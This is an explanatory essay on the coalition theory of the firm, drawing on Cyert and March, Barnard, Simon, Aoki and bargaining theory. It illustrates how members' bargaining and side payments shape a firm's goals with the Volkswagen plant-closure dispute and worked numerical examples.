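# The business firm as a coalition that bargains over its goals

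## The problem of saying what a firm wants

The coalition theory of the firm explains where a company's goals come from. James March, a political scientist, and Richard Cyert, an economist, developed it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and published it in March's article "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962) and their joint book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of the people and groups whose support it needs and who therefore have a say in what it does. Managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers all belong to the coalition, and they want different things. On this account, the firm's goals in a given year are whatever terms its members have reached with one another for the time being.

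A dispute over plant closures at Volkswagen illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026 German newspapers reported that Oliver Blume, the company's chief executive, had proposed to end vehicle production at several German plants. *Tensions rise at Volkswagen as workers demand clarity on factory closures* (Simsek, 2026) cites Der Spiegel's report that production would end at Zwickau and Emden within five years, at Hannover in 2032 and at Audi's Neckarsulm plant in 2034, potentially putting around 40,000 jobs at risk. The supervisory board, which oversees the managers and includes representatives of both employees and shareholders, rejected the plan by 12 votes to 7, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Labour representatives led the opposition together with the state of Lower Saxony, which owns 20% of the company.

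By early September, according to n-tv's *Bericht* (2026), the management board had decided to give up the same four sites. The supervisory board then approved a compromise. According to Finance.ua's *Volkswagen погодив план найбільшої реструктуризації в історії*, the terms were 50,000 further job cuts, a gradual end to model production at the four plants over the next decade, and a search for alternatives for the sites. The managers had considered calling an extraordinary shareholders' meeting to bypass the workers and Lower Saxony, but the deal postponed that. Volkswagen's shares closed 7.9% higher.

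We cannot simply say that Volkswagen wanted to close the plants, because Blume wanted to and the labour representatives did not. Nor can we say that the owners wanted to, because Lower Saxony is an owner and voted with labour.

Managers disagree among themselves too. If a plant builds a single slow-selling model, the sales managers may want to keep the model because a broad range is easier to sell. The production managers may prefer long runs of fewer models elsewhere, and the finance director may be most concerned about cash. *Overt Interfunctional Conflict (and its Reduction Through Business Strategy)* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1995) presents a formal model of the conflict between sales and production, in which each department makes arguments that damage the other's position.

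### The textbook firm

In the economics that Cyert and March had learned, a firm wants profit. The textbook model treats the firm as one decision maker who knows every available option and what each would bring in, and picks the most profitable. If R(q) is the revenue from selling q units and C(q) is the cost of making them, the decision maker chooses q to maximize R(q) − C(q). This usually means expanding output until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue.

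Deciding whether to close a plant involves the same kind of calculation. Suppose a plant takes in €900 million a year and costs €950 million, of which €100 million is rent that the firm owes whether the plant runs or not. The accounts show a loss of €50 million. But closing would give up €900 million to save €850 million, so a profit maximizer keeps the plant open until the lease runs out and then shuts it. Workers enter this calculation as a wage bill and customers as a demand curve. Anyone with the same figures gets the same answer, so there is nothing to negotiate.

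Economists had decent reasons to assume that firms maximize profit. Shareholders differ in their tastes (a retired one wants dividends now, a young one wants growth), but if they can freely sell their shares or borrow against them, both are better off when the firm is worth more, because they can use the extra value however they like. They can therefore agree to tell the managers to maximize the firm's value. Competition also supports the assumption, since firms that pass up a lot of profit tend to lose out to firms that don't.

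Neither reason holds in every case. A state government presumably cares about jobs in the state as well as dividends, and a higher share price does not make up for lost jobs. The argument from competition is weaker where a firm has few rivals, since such a firm can survive while earning less than it could. Augier notes in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* that Oliver Williamson, a Carnegie doctoral student who later became a leading theorist of why firms exist, argued in his early work that the profit assumption worked only under strong competition.

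### Where the theory came from

According to Augier, Cyert and March began by trying to improve models of oligopoly pricing, that is, of how a few large sellers set prices, by drawing on research about organizations. They worked at Carnegie's new business school, which the Ford Foundation supported as part of a programme to build up the behavioural sciences. Their colleagues included Herbert Simon, who had argued that people decide with limited knowledge and attention, and Franco Modigliani, John Muth and Merton Miller, economists who had much more faith in rational models. The two groups seem to have got on well.

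*Behavioral theory of the firm* (Augier, 2013) describes how Cyert and March's book grew out of a series of papers from the mid to late 1950s. They signed a one-page publishing agreement in 1958 and missed its 1960 deadline by three years. Standard price theory can predict which way prices move when a tax goes up. Cyert and March wanted more to explain something it left out, how people inside a particular firm arrive at a price, than to replace it.

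Scholars disagree somewhat about how much of this was new. *Perspective—Administrative Behavior*, an essay on the book's ancestry, presents it as the culmination of work that Simon began with *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, sees a large difference between Simon and March. In his reading, Simon mainly asked how an organization gets tolerable results from people who cannot know or calculate everything, while March asked what happens when those people want different things. A comparison of the books supports Gibbons. March and Simon gave conflict of interest at least a chapter in *Organizations* (1958), but Augier finds it much more central to the 1963 book. The difference matters here because a firm whose members have limited understanding but agree on a goal still has a goal.

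March wrote the 1962 article for political scientists. He observed that they had studied only governments and economists had studied only markets, so hardly anyone was studying the politics inside a company. He described the executive as a political broker who cannot end conflict by paying the participants and getting them to agree on a higher common purpose. The book states the underlying claim: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

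The review article *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* identifies the central problem of Cyert and March's chapter "Organizational goals" as what it means to speak of an organization's goals if only individuals can truly have goals. Cyert and March answered that the goals come out of continuous bargaining and learning among the members, who win one another's support with side payments, including money and promises about policy. They concluded that a manager cannot treat the firm as a simple instrument. Their impression, which they did not present as a measurement, was that most managers spend much more time and energy on managing their coalition than on dealing with the outside world.

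### Some terms for wanting and choosing

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the theory of individual choice. A search for a flat is enough to explain it.

Suppose Anna can score her housing options so that she always prefers the one with the higher score: 10 for the flat by the river, 6 for the flat near the station and 0 for staying where she is. This scoring is a utility function. An expected-utility maximizer also uses such scores to choose under risk, weighting each score by its probability and taking the option with the highest average. Suppose Anna can take the station flat today or hold out for a 50% chance of the river flat, and has to stay where she is if she doesn't get it. Holding out is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she takes the station flat. At a 70% chance, holding out is worth 7, so she waits. Anna counts as an expected-utility maximizer if she chooses as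 though she did this calculation, even if she never does it.

The description also requires her preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two flats, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose Anna cannot choose between a flat near her mother and a flat near her work. If she found them equally good, taking €20 off the rent of either would make her prefer that one. If she still cannot choose after the discount, she has not ranked the two flats, and her preferences are incomplete.

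Satisficing, a term Simon introduced, means accepting an option that is good enough on every count instead of looking for the best. For example, Anna sets limits of €900 for rent and 30 minutes for the commute, and signs for the first flat that meets both. One could still call this maximizing if she stopped because further searching was not worth the trouble, but to judge that she would need a fair idea of the flats she has not yet seen. Simon and his colleagues thought people often lack this sort of knowledge.

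A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If Anna has a small quiet room, Ben has a large noisy one, and each would rather have the other's, swapping rooms is a Pareto improvement. Closing a car plant is not one, unless the workers who lose their jobs get enough in return.

Anna and Ben also agree in writing to keep the kitchen clean and to split repairs fairly. This is an incomplete contract, an agreement that cannot specify, or cannot enforce, what each party must do in every circumstance. They cannot list everything that might break, and no court will rule on whether the kitchen is clean.

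Gibbons gives a reason to expect such gaps inside firms in particular. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work perfectly. If firms take over where contracts between separate parties work badly, then contracts will often work badly inside firms too. If contracts worked well there, sales and production could sign one covering every future product decision, settle up with one payment, and stop arguing. The Volkswagen compromise has the same weakness, since it is hard to see how anyone could write down in 2026 what will count in 2031 as a proper search for an alternative for Emden.

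### Disagreement, bargaining and the missing objective

With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that readers of Cyert and March often run together:

- The members of a firm disagree about what it should do.
- The firm's goals result from bargaining among them.
- The firm's behaviour fits no single objective.

The last claim is by far the strongest, and it does not follow from disagreement and bargaining. Suppose workers and owners disagree at first but eventually agree to count each job kept as worth €20,000 of profit a year. Plan A earns €100 million and keeps 3,000 jobs, so it scores 160 million. Plan B earns €130 million and keeps 1,000 jobs, so it scores 150 million. The firm picks A, so it is no longer maximizing profit. Its goal came from a bargain, but as long as the agreement holds, the firm behaves exactly as if it were maximizing a single score.

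Williamson's chapter in the 1963 book, for example, models managers who pursue their own interests, which include things other than profit. The managers and owners want different things, but the firm's behaviour still fits one objective, the managers' own. Even open conflict can coexist with the profit motive. Rotemberg and Saloner show that a firm gains from the information that the sales and production departments reveal when they attack each other's arguments, although they can fight more than is good for profit.

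Bargaining can also leave a firm without a consistent ranking of its options. Suppose three groups rank three plans for a plant. The workers would most like to keep it as it is, then to convert it to a new model, then to close it. Finance would most like to close it, then to keep it, and would least like to pay for a conversion. Sales would most like to convert it, then to close it and spend the money on other models, then to keep it as it is. If they vote on two plans at a time, keeping beats converting, converting beats closing, and closing beats keeping, each time by two groups to one. No utility function over the three plans can reproduce these choices, because keeping would have to score higher than closing to fit the first two votes and lower to fit the third.

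Cyert and March were more careful on this point than the slogan about collectivities suggests. They wrote that unresolved conflict makes it "exceedingly difficult" to build a useful theory of how organizations decide if the theory requires their goals to be consistent, and that bargaining "will not necessarily" produce consistent goals. Both statements leave room for firms with consistent goals, though how common such firms are is an empirical question.

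The evidence is hard to get. A board that rejects a plan in July and accepts a version of it in September may have no stable objective, or it may have had one all along and been offered better terms, or learned something over the summer about tariffs or Chinese competitors. The members' weights may also have changed. If the threat of a shareholders' meeting strengthened the managers' bargaining position, the firm could have had one objective in July and another in September. And if any objective is allowed, every record of choices fits some objective, since one can always give the top score to whatever the firm did. The strong claim can only be tested against an objective that someone states in advance and holds fixed. The Volkswagen dispute establishes that the members disagreed and bargained, but it does not rule out a single objective that fits what the company did.

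## What keeps members in the coalition

Members must find it worthwhile to belong to a firm before they can bargain over its goals. Cyert and March took their account of membership from three earlier books: Chester Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947), and March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958). All three treat membership as an exchange in which a member receives inducements, such as wages, dividends, goods or prestige, in return for contributions, such as work, capital or purchases.

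### From Barnard to March and Simon

Barnard, who was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, thought that people cooperate to get things they want and cannot get alone. As Mano (1994) explains in *The Differences between Barnard's and Simon's Concepts of Organization Equilibrium*, Barnard held that a person keeps contributing as long as the inducements give him more satisfaction than he gives up by contributing. Since everyone wants to get more than they give up, the organization has to produce a surplus. Barnard saw two ways to do this. The organization can give each member things that it can easily provide and that the member values highly, or it can coordinate people so that they produce more together than they would separately. He expected most of the surplus to come from coordination.

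Simon sorted the members by what they receive. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note on his 1947 book, lists three groups. Customers pay money because they want the product. Entrepreneurs want profit, growth, power and prestige. Employees work for wages and other rewards that usually have little to do with the organization's goals. Each group's contributions help supply what the others receive, since customers' money covers the wages and employees' work makes the product. The organization survives if the contributions are large enough, and of the right kinds, to supply all the inducements. This affects the firm's goals, because a firm that is losing its customers has to change what it offers or find new ones.

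Mano complains that Simon dropped Barnard's main point. In Mano's reading, Simon asked only whether contributions and inducements balance, and ignored how an organization creates a surplus. I would call this reading too strong only in light of another passage that Mano himself quotes, in which managers try to get as much as they can for employees and for the organization out of a given amount of money and labour.

 

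When an organization is in trouble, someone who looks only at the balance between members' contributions and rewards will ask which member should get less, while Barnard would first ask whether the members could work together better.

March and Simon gave more weight to the alternatives that members have elsewhere. Their theory of why employees quit rests on how desirable and how easy it is to move, according to *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* (Hom, Lee and colleagues, 2017). *James March and Organization Theory*, a set of notes on March's work, adds that members judge inducements and contributions by their own values, which need not be economic.

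Let I be what the inducements are worth to a member, C what the contributions cost her, and A what she would gain, on balance, from her best alternative. The participation condition is that she stays as long as I − C ≥ A. (If we count the lost alternative as part of what she contributes, this is the same as saying that the inducements must be worth at least the contributions.)

Suppose a machinist earns €3,000 a month and values the company of her colleagues at €300. She would need €1,800 to make up for the effort and the commute, so the job leaves her €1,500 ahead. Another factory pays €3,300, but she knows nobody there and would need €2,000 to make up for the effort and the longer commute. That job would leave her only €1,300 ahead, so she stays. If the other factory then raises its pay by €300, she would be €1,600 ahead there, so she leaves, even though her present job has not changed.

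### The zone of acceptance

Most members know roughly what they have agreed to give. A supplier delivers an agreed tonnage of steel, and a lender provides a fixed sum. An employee makes a much vaguer agreement to do what a manager tells her, within limits. Those limits mark her zone of acceptance, the range of orders she obeys without asking whether they suit her. Simon took the idea from Barnard, who called it the zone of indifference.

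In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared an employment agreement with a sales contract, in which the seller promises one specific thing. He modelled when both sides would prefer employment to a sales contract, and how much authority they would then give the employer.

Suppose a shop owner hires Tom on Monday for a day's work on Friday. She is equally likely to need packing or stocktaking, but does not yet know which. The task she turns out to need will be worth €200 to her, and the other €100. Tom would do the packing for €80 and the stocktaking for €90. If they agree on packing alone, she can expect €150 worth of work at a cost to Tom of €80, so they gain €70 between them. If Tom agrees to do whichever task she picks, she gets €200 worth of work at an average cost to him of €85, so they gain €115. Some wage will therefore make both prefer the second agreement.

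Now suppose that stocktaking involves an unsafe ladder and Tom would want at least €250 for it. Once they have fixed the wage, the owner will still order stocktaking whenever she needs it, so Tom's average cost rises to €165 and their joint gain falls to €35. They do better to agree on packing alone. *Formal and Real Authority* quotes Simon's term "area of acceptance" for the set of tasks that the worker leaves to the boss.

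Because employees accept a range of orders in return for pay and other inducements, the members of a coalition do not have to bargain over every decision. A Volkswagen worker in Emden probably lets a manager decide which model she assembles this week. She has no such reason to accept a decision to close the plant, because closure would end the inducements.

The essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* objects that Simon assumed cooperation where he needed to explain it, and left out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. The objection has some force here, because the zone of acceptance helps to explain why a worker obeys an order but not what the managers are trying to achieve by giving it. In the 1947 book, a "control group" sets those aims. The same essay quotes Simon's later remark that ideas about power and multiple constituencies follow naturally from the balance of inducements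 and contributions.

### Why membership does not settle the goal

A hypothetical firm takes in 100 a year from its customers. Each of the other members has a minimum demand, which is the least it will accept to stay in the coalition.

| Member | Minimum demand | After outside wages rise |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 45 | 55 |
| Suppliers | 25 | 25 |
| Lenders | 10 | 10 |
| Shareholders | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 102 |

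At first the firm can meet every demand and have 8 left over. Cyert and March called such a surplus organizational slack. If the shareholders get all of it, they receive 20, and the firm looks just like the textbook profit maximizer, with the other members' demands as its costs. If the workers get all of it, they receive 53. The firm could also spend the 8 on keeping open a plant that loses 8 a year. In all three cases, every member stays, although the firm is pursuing quite different goals.

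The participation condition rules out some goals. If the plant lost 9 a year, at least one group would get less than its minimum and leave. But a great many goals may pass this test. Simon (1951), in *A Comparison of Organization Theories*, proposed a framework for comparing the economist's theory of the firm with the theory of organizational equilibrium. The main difference, which the example illustrates, is that the economist's theory identifies the most profitable plan, while the equilibrium theory identifies every plan the organization could survive.

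In practice, the members may not know how much there is to divide. A union whose members would stay for 45 has reason to say they need 50. If the managers believe it, they will think the surplus is 3 rather than 8.

When outside wages rise, the workers' minimum goes up to 55 and the total of the four minimums to 102, so no division of 100 can keep all four groups. The firm might keep them all for a while by borrowing or putting off repairs, but a lasting agreement requires changing what it produces or how, for example by replacing a weak product with one that sells for more.

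Barnard's point about inducements that cost the firm little suggests another solution. Suppose the workers would value control over their shifts at 5, and reorganizing the shifts would cost the firm 2. They would then stay for 50 in pay plus the new shifts, and the firm would spend 52 on them. The total would come to 99, so the coalition could survive on the same revenue.

### Why employees leave

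Researchers have tested the participation condition mostly on employees, so there is little evidence about lenders, suppliers or shareholders. They usually measure employees' attitudes once and then record who quits over the following months or years.

Tett and Meyer (1993), in *Job Satisfaction, Organizational Commitment, Turnover Intention, and Turnover*, combined results from 178 samples in 155 studies. Employees who were more satisfied with their jobs were less likely to leave (a correlation of −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship), and so were those more committed to the organization (−0.33). The best predictor of leaving was intending to leave or thinking about it (0.45). These correlations are corrected for unreliable questionnaires and for leaving being a yes-or-no outcome.

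The correlations have the signs the theory predicts, but they are modest. A correlation of −0.25 means that satisfaction accounts for only about 6% of the variation in leaving. Tett and Meyer warn that the true relationships could be stronger, because some samples probably included people who had been fired. The relationships could also be weaker, because studies that find no relationship are less likely to be published.

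Satisfaction predicted thoughts of leaving much better, with a correlation of −0.58. A gap like this is expected if many unhappy employees have nowhere better to go, though part of it may arise because the same person answered both questionnaire items. Studies of the job market provide better evidence. Hom and colleagues report that attitudes and intentions to quit have a stronger effect on leaving when other jobs are easy to find. This supports the idea that members compare what they have with what they could get, and do not leave merely because they are dissatisfied.

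Some findings are harder to fit into this account. In 1994 Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell argued that people often leave because of a "shock", an event that makes them think about quitting, rather than because dissatisfaction has built up. Examples include an unsolicited job offer and a boss's demand that an employee break the law. Hom and colleagues conclude that shocks drive more departures than dissatisfaction does, but much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who had already left and may have misremembered why.

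Most shocks are compatible with the participation condition, though shocks do count against the view that people leave mainly because they dislike their jobs. A job offer raises the value of the best alternative, and an order to commit a crime makes contributing more burdensome. Impulsive quitters are harder to reconcile with the condition. Hom and colleagues describe research on "hobos", who drift from job to job and quit when they get bored, without comparing jobs. Even if the condition predicts when these workers leave, it does not describe how they decide.

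A dissatisfied employee may stay but put in less effort, or try to improve the job, for example by helping to organize a union. A firm can therefore keep all its members while they contribute less, and a low quit rate does not prove that they are content with the terms.

### The charge of circularity

According to the theory, a worker stays because her inducements are sufficient. If the only evidence that they are sufficient is that she stays, the theory explains nothing, because it would fit any pattern of staying and leaving.

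March and Simon saw this danger and replied that a test of the theory must measure whether people join, stay or leave separately from how each person values the balance of inducements and contributions. Job satisfaction was their main candidate for the second measurement. According to Mano, they also distinguished the point at which an employee begins to express dissatisfaction from the point at which she leaves. An employee with no good alternatives can be very dissatisfied and still be far from leaving.

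This reply seems right, though limited, since the correlation between satisfaction and leaving could have been zero and was not. But measures of inducements are not always clearly separate from measures of leaving. Asking people whether they plan to leave reveals very little about their inducements, so the highest of Tett and Meyer's three correlations, between planning to leave and leaving, is the least useful for this purpose.

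A similar problem affects the results for commitment. The standard questionnaire has a 15-item version and a 9-item version, and several researchers suspected that the six extra items partly measure the intention to quit. Tett and Meyer found a correlation between commitment and leaving of −0.39 with the long version and −0.24 with the short one. If the suspicion is correct, the long version overstates the effect of commitment because it partly measures whether people intend to leave.

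A stronger test is to change the inducements and observe the effect. Hom and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Charles Hulin, who concluded that a company programme begun in 1964 had raised job satisfaction and so reduced the number of people who quit in 1966. The study lacked random assignment, so a change in the local job market might account for some of the fall.

Even with separate measurements, a defender of the theory can explain away a failed prediction by adding another inducement. Research on "job embeddedness" has found that ties to colleagues and the community help predict who stays, even after accounting for job attitudes and perceived alternatives. Some people keep jobs they dislike because moving would disrupt their children's schooling. A researcher can reasonably count this as an inducement to stay, but only if they decide to do so before finding out who stayed.

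## How members trade policies for support

The participation condition leaves a firm with many goals that its members would tolerate, and their bargaining narrows the choice. The chapter "Organizational Goals" in Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* divides this process into three steps. First, members bargain over who belongs to the coalition and on what general terms. Budgets, job definitions and precedents then stabilize those terms and fill in the details. Finally, members revise the terms as they learn how things are going.

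### From a bargain to a budget

Suppose a new chief executive takes over a company that makes kitchen appliances. She needs the support of the sales director, the union and the bank. She promises the sales director a full range of models, promises the union that the older of the two factories will stay open, and promises the bank that debt will fall. These promises are the coalition's general terms, but nobody has decided how many models make a full range or how fast the debt has to fall.

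The budget supplies some of the missing detail by giving sales enough money for twelve models, say, and the old factory €4 million for repairs. Cyert and March treated a budget as a set of commitments among the members as well as a way to plan and control spending, since each department plans around its share and will object if someone takes it away. Job definitions also act as commitments. If choosing the models is part of the sales director's job, he doesn't have to win the argument again whenever someone wants to drop one. In return, he leaves the factories to the production managers.

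Departments start each new budget from what they had last year, and whoever wants a big change has to justify it. Cyert and March thought members mostly accept such precedents as binding. An accident of one year's bargaining can therefore shape many later budgets.

Then a large retailer goes bankrupt and the company's sales fall by 15%. The bank wants its money sooner, and the old factory is half idle. The members change their demands, partly because experience changes what they count as good enough. The terms they agree on go into the next budget. So at any moment, most terms are fixed and a few are in dispute.

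### Why so many payments are promises

In a passage that Gibbons quotes, Cyert and March wrote that side payments "represent the central process of goal specification", because many of them are promises about policy. They rejected the view that a coalition earns a sum of money and then shares it out, with each side payment just a part of the total.

The chief executive can win the sales director's support with money or with a policy. If she gives him a bonus of €50,000, the company has €50,000 less and makes the same appliances as before. If she promises him a full range of models, the company makes different appliances, in shorter production runs, and keeps more of them in stock. This also changes how much money there will be to share.

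Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields, such as strategy and organizations, over others, such as finance and accounting. The school's goal of being strong in strategy may then be what the dean had to offer to get enough support, though someone who later asks about the goal might look for a reason in the market for business degrees.

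The dean could in principle have offered money, but some members want the policy itself. A professor of strategy probably wants colleagues in her field, and Lower Saxony wants jobs in Lower Saxony. Members can't simply pay each other, because contracts inside firms are incomplete and many decisions are, in Gibbons's word, not contractible. Gibbons also quotes the economist Bengt Holmström, who concluded after 25 years of work on the subject that strong financial incentives within firms can be very dysfunctional.

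A promise is riskier than a bonus for the sales director, because he can bank €50,000 but will need several years to find out whether he got the full range he was promised.

### Vague and inconsistent terms

The chief executive's promises are inevitably incomplete, and she also has a reason to keep them vague. If she promises to "secure the future" of the old factory, the union may take this to mean keeping jobs there while the finance director takes it to mean selling the factory to a competitor, so both can support her. Cyert and March observed that firms often state objectives too general to guide any particular decision. Members can agree on such objectives because nearly any policy fits them.

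However, a union that has been through a closure before will give little in return for a vague promise to secure the future, and may hold out for a written guarantee with a date. We should therefore expect the vaguest promises where members trust the managers, don't care very much, or can't check what they get.

The promises may also conflict. Suppose the full range costs €12 million a year, the old factory €8 million, and the debt repayments €10 million. In a normal year the company has €32 million to spend, so it can keep all three promises. After the retailer's bankruptcy it has €24 million, which is not enough. The chief executive need not have deceived anyone, since the promises were consistent when she made them.

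Even in a normal year, someone would have to add up the costs to know this. Cyert and March thought that members seldom consider all of a firm's objectives at once. Managers discuss the debt with the bank in spring and the product range with retailers in autumn, and each discussion can go smoothly even though the resulting commitments conflict. Cyert and March thought that how well a firm reconciles its commitments depends, among other things, on its leaders' skill, the order in which demands arrive, and how scarce resources are.

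### Why the commitments last

Members can easily find excuses to reopen terms this loose, but renegotiating them is costly. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argued that the crucial cost of doing business through markets is the cost of bargaining over short-term arrangements between independent parties. They used this to explain why some transactions take place inside formal organizations instead. But an organization whose departments renegotiated every line of the budget each month would incur the same cost internally. A department that challenges another's share of the budget also risks a challenge to its own.

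People also adapt to a commitment once it exists. The sales director hires staff who know the smaller product lines, and the old factory buys tools to make them. If the company adopts sales growth as its main target, every department starts to favour policies that look good by that measure. The business school's new strategy professors will vote at the next faculty meeting. Gibbons mentions recent economic models in which working relationships are hard to build and change, so an organization's performance depends on its history.

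A policy can last a long time because it is profitable, even if no member bargained for it. A profit maximizer, for example, would keep a full range of models for decades if the range made money. The two explanations are easier to tell apart when the policy has clearly become unprofitable or the member who demanded it has left.

### What formal theories of bargaining assume

Many game-theoretic methods for predicting how a group will share its earnings assume transferable utility, which means that members can pass value to one another one for one, usually as money. The worth of any group S is then a single number, v(S), the most its members can earn together without anyone else.

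A bakery has an owner and two bakers, Carla and David. Nobody earns anything without the owner, who has the oven. The bakery earns €60,000 with one baker and €90,000 with both. How should the three divide the €90,000?

The core is the set of divisions that give every subgroup S at least v(S), so that no subgroup can do better by leaving. The owner and Carla can earn €60,000 without David, so they must get at least that much between them, which leaves David at most €30,000. Carla can also get at most €30,000, for the same reason. A division that gives the owner €50,000 and each baker €20,000 is in the core. Giving the owner €20,000 and each baker €35,000 would fall outside it, because the owner and Carla would get only €55,000 together.

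The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, selects one division. It considers every possible order in which the three people could arrive at the bakery and pays each person the average of what they add on arrival. Carla adds nothing in the three orders where she arrives before the owner. She adds €60,000 when she arrives second, after the owner, and €30,000 in each of the two orders where she arrives last. Her average is (€60,000 + €30,000 + €30,000) / 6, or €20,000. David also gets €20,000, and the owner gets €50,000.

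The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, is simplest with two parties. Let u₁ and u₂ be what an agreement is worth to each of them, and d₁ and d₂ what each gets if they fail to agree. The solution is the agreement that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose Carla is the only baker and could earn €20,000 elsewhere, while the owner would earn nothing without her. They have €60,000 to divide. The product of their gains is largest when Carla gets €40,000 and the owner gets €20,000, which leaves each of them €20,000 better off than without a deal.

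All this works tolerably well for a bakery. It is much harder to apply to the appliance company:

- **Transferable utility.** The sales director may want his full range more than any bonus the company could decently pay him, so the chief executive can't turn policy into money one for one. The total to divide also depends on which promises she makes.
- **The core.** We need to know what each subgroup could earn without the others. The sales department can't walk off with its part of the company and run it alone. It gets its way by making trouble or winning allies, and what it gains depends on how everyone else responds.
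- **The Shapley value.** According to Gibbons, it assumes that decisions are contractible. We could calculate Carla's contribution because we knew what the bakery would earn in each case. If her work is worth €60,000 only when the owner later keeps a promise to buy a second oven, there is no settled figure to average.
- **The Nash bargaining solution.** This does not need transferable utility, but both sides must know the possible agreements and what would happen without one, and must be able to bind themselves to their choice. The union may have no idea what the managers would do if talks failed, and nobody may yet have thought of the best plan for the old factory.

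These objections apply to using the theories to describe how firms settle their goals. The Shapley value could still help someone advise the members on a fair division.

### Aoki's bargain between shareholders and employees

*A Model of the Firm as a Stockholder-Employee Cooperative Game* (Aoki, 1980) uses bargaining theory in a way much closer to Cyert and March. In Aoki's model, shareholders and employees earn more together than they could apart, and bargain over the firm's growth as well as pay. Employees care about growth because an expanding firm has more promotions to offer. Managers mediate between the two groups.

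A simplified example shows why it matters that growth is part of the bargain. Suppose if the firm grows slowly, it has €60 million for shareholders and employees to divide, beyond what they could get elsewhere. If it grows fast, it has only €50 million in cash, but employees get promotions they value at €20 million.

If the two sides bargain only over pay, expecting slow growth, they might take €30 million each. Managers who act for the shareholders will then choose slow growth, because fast growth would leave the shareholders with €20 million. If the two sides bargain over pay and growth together, they can agree on fast growth, with €35 million for the shareholders and €15 million in extra pay for the employees. Counting the promotions, the employees also get €35 million, so each side is €5 million better off than under slow growth.

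This is the Nash bargaining solution for two equally strong sides. If the shareholders were stronger, they might get €49 million of the €70 million and the employees €21 million, but the firm would still grow fast. As long as the members can compensate one another in money, they gain by choosing the plan that produces the most value, and their relative strength affects only how they divide it.

That result depends on flexible pay. Suppose an industry-wide agreement fixes the employees' extra pay at €30 million. Slow growth is then worth 30 to each side, while fast growth is worth 20 to the shareholders and 50 to the employees. If these are the only two plans, Nash's formula selects fast growth, since 20 × 50 = 1,000 and 30 × 30 = 900. To represent stronger shareholders, we can raise their gain to the third power. Slow growth now scores 30³ × 30 = 810,000 and fast growth 20³ × 50 = 400,000,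 so the firm grows slowly. With pay fixed, the firm's policy depends on which side is stronger. Cyert and March's claim that bargaining sets a firm's goals therefore matters most where members can't easily compensate one another with money.

Aoki later treated the shareholders' firm and the worker-controlled firm as special cases of one model, with different bargaining weights. Svejnar's *On the theory of a participatory firm* took a similar approach to firms in which several groups decide policy together. Its two models also contain the established theories as limiting cases. Svejnar had real firms in mind, mostly in countries with strong unions and laws giving employees a part in management.

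These models are less radical than Cyert and March's account in that a single formula scores every plan once the weights and fallbacks are fixed, though a firm that follows the formula may not maximize expected utility. The models are easiest to handle when there are two sides and neither can do anything without the other. With three members, two can leave out the third.

### Dividing €90 million by majority

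Suppose the production, sales and research departments have to divide an investment budget of €90 million, and any two of them can decide the split. Few companies hold such votes, but majority rule is a reasonable model of any firm in which some groups can make a decision without the others' agreement.

| Split | Production | Sales | Research | Loses to | Departments that prefer the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
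| A | 45 | 45 | 0 | B | Sales, research |
| B | 0 | 50 | 40 | C | Production, research |
| C | 40 | 0 | 50 | A | Production, sales |

Production and sales start by taking 45 each. Research, which has nothing, offers sales 50 and keeps 40 for itself. Production now has nothing, so it offers research 50 and keeps 40. That leaves sales with nothing, so it goes back to production and proposes 45 each.

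No other split would be safe either. A split is safe only if every pair of departments already has 90 between them, since otherwise a pair could take the whole budget and both gain. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 270. That sum counts each department twice, so the three departments would need at least 135 altogether, and there are only 90. The core, which is the set of safe splits, is therefore empty. The Shapley value gives each department 30, which looks fair, but production and sales would both prefer to divide the budget between themselves and get 45 each.

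The budget votes cycle even though each department wants the same thing, a larger share for itself. The earlier votes on whether to keep, convert or close a plant also cycled, but the members' different priorities could explain that.

Something else has to stop the repeated bargaining, and precedent could do so. If last year's split stands unless all three departments agree to change it, any split of the full 90 is stable, because a change that helps one department hurts another, which would refuse it. The department that did well in the first year then keeps its advantage.

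A voting procedure can also settle the dispute. Suppose the departments vote on two splits and then vote between the winner and the remaining one. If A and B go first, B wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, C wins and then loses to A. The split that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the budget.

Caution may also help. Sales might turn down research's offer of 50 if it expects production to respond with split C, which would leave sales with nothing. Only observation can show how often alliances in real firms shift.

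### Trading votes

Members can also build a majority by trading promises on separate issues. Suppose the production department wants a new assembly line and the sales department wants new showrooms. The figures below are each project's value to each department, after allowing for the money it would take from other departments' plans.

| Decision | Production | Sales | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
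| Assembly line only | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| Showrooms only | −2 | +5 | −2 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the departments vote on each project separately and consider only that project, both projects fail by two votes to one. But production and sales can agree to vote for each other's projects. Both projects then pass, and each of those departments ends up 3 ahead. The company now has a policy of building assembly lines and showrooms, although a majority of departments opposed each one.

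Research can try to break up the alliance by offering to vote for the showrooms if sales votes against the assembly line. Sales would get 5 instead of 3, and research would lose 2 instead of 4. Production and research would then both prefer neither project, and from there production and sales would gain by reviving their original trade. Vote trading can therefore cycle, just as the division of the €90 million did.

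The trade can hold because production and sales will need each other again. If sales breaks its promise, it gains 5 this year but can expect nothing next year, because production will no longer support the showrooms and research supported them only to stop the assembly line. If sales keeps its promise, it gets 3 this year and can hope for another 3 next year. Sales does better by keeping its promise as long as it cares enough about next year and expects production to keep its side.

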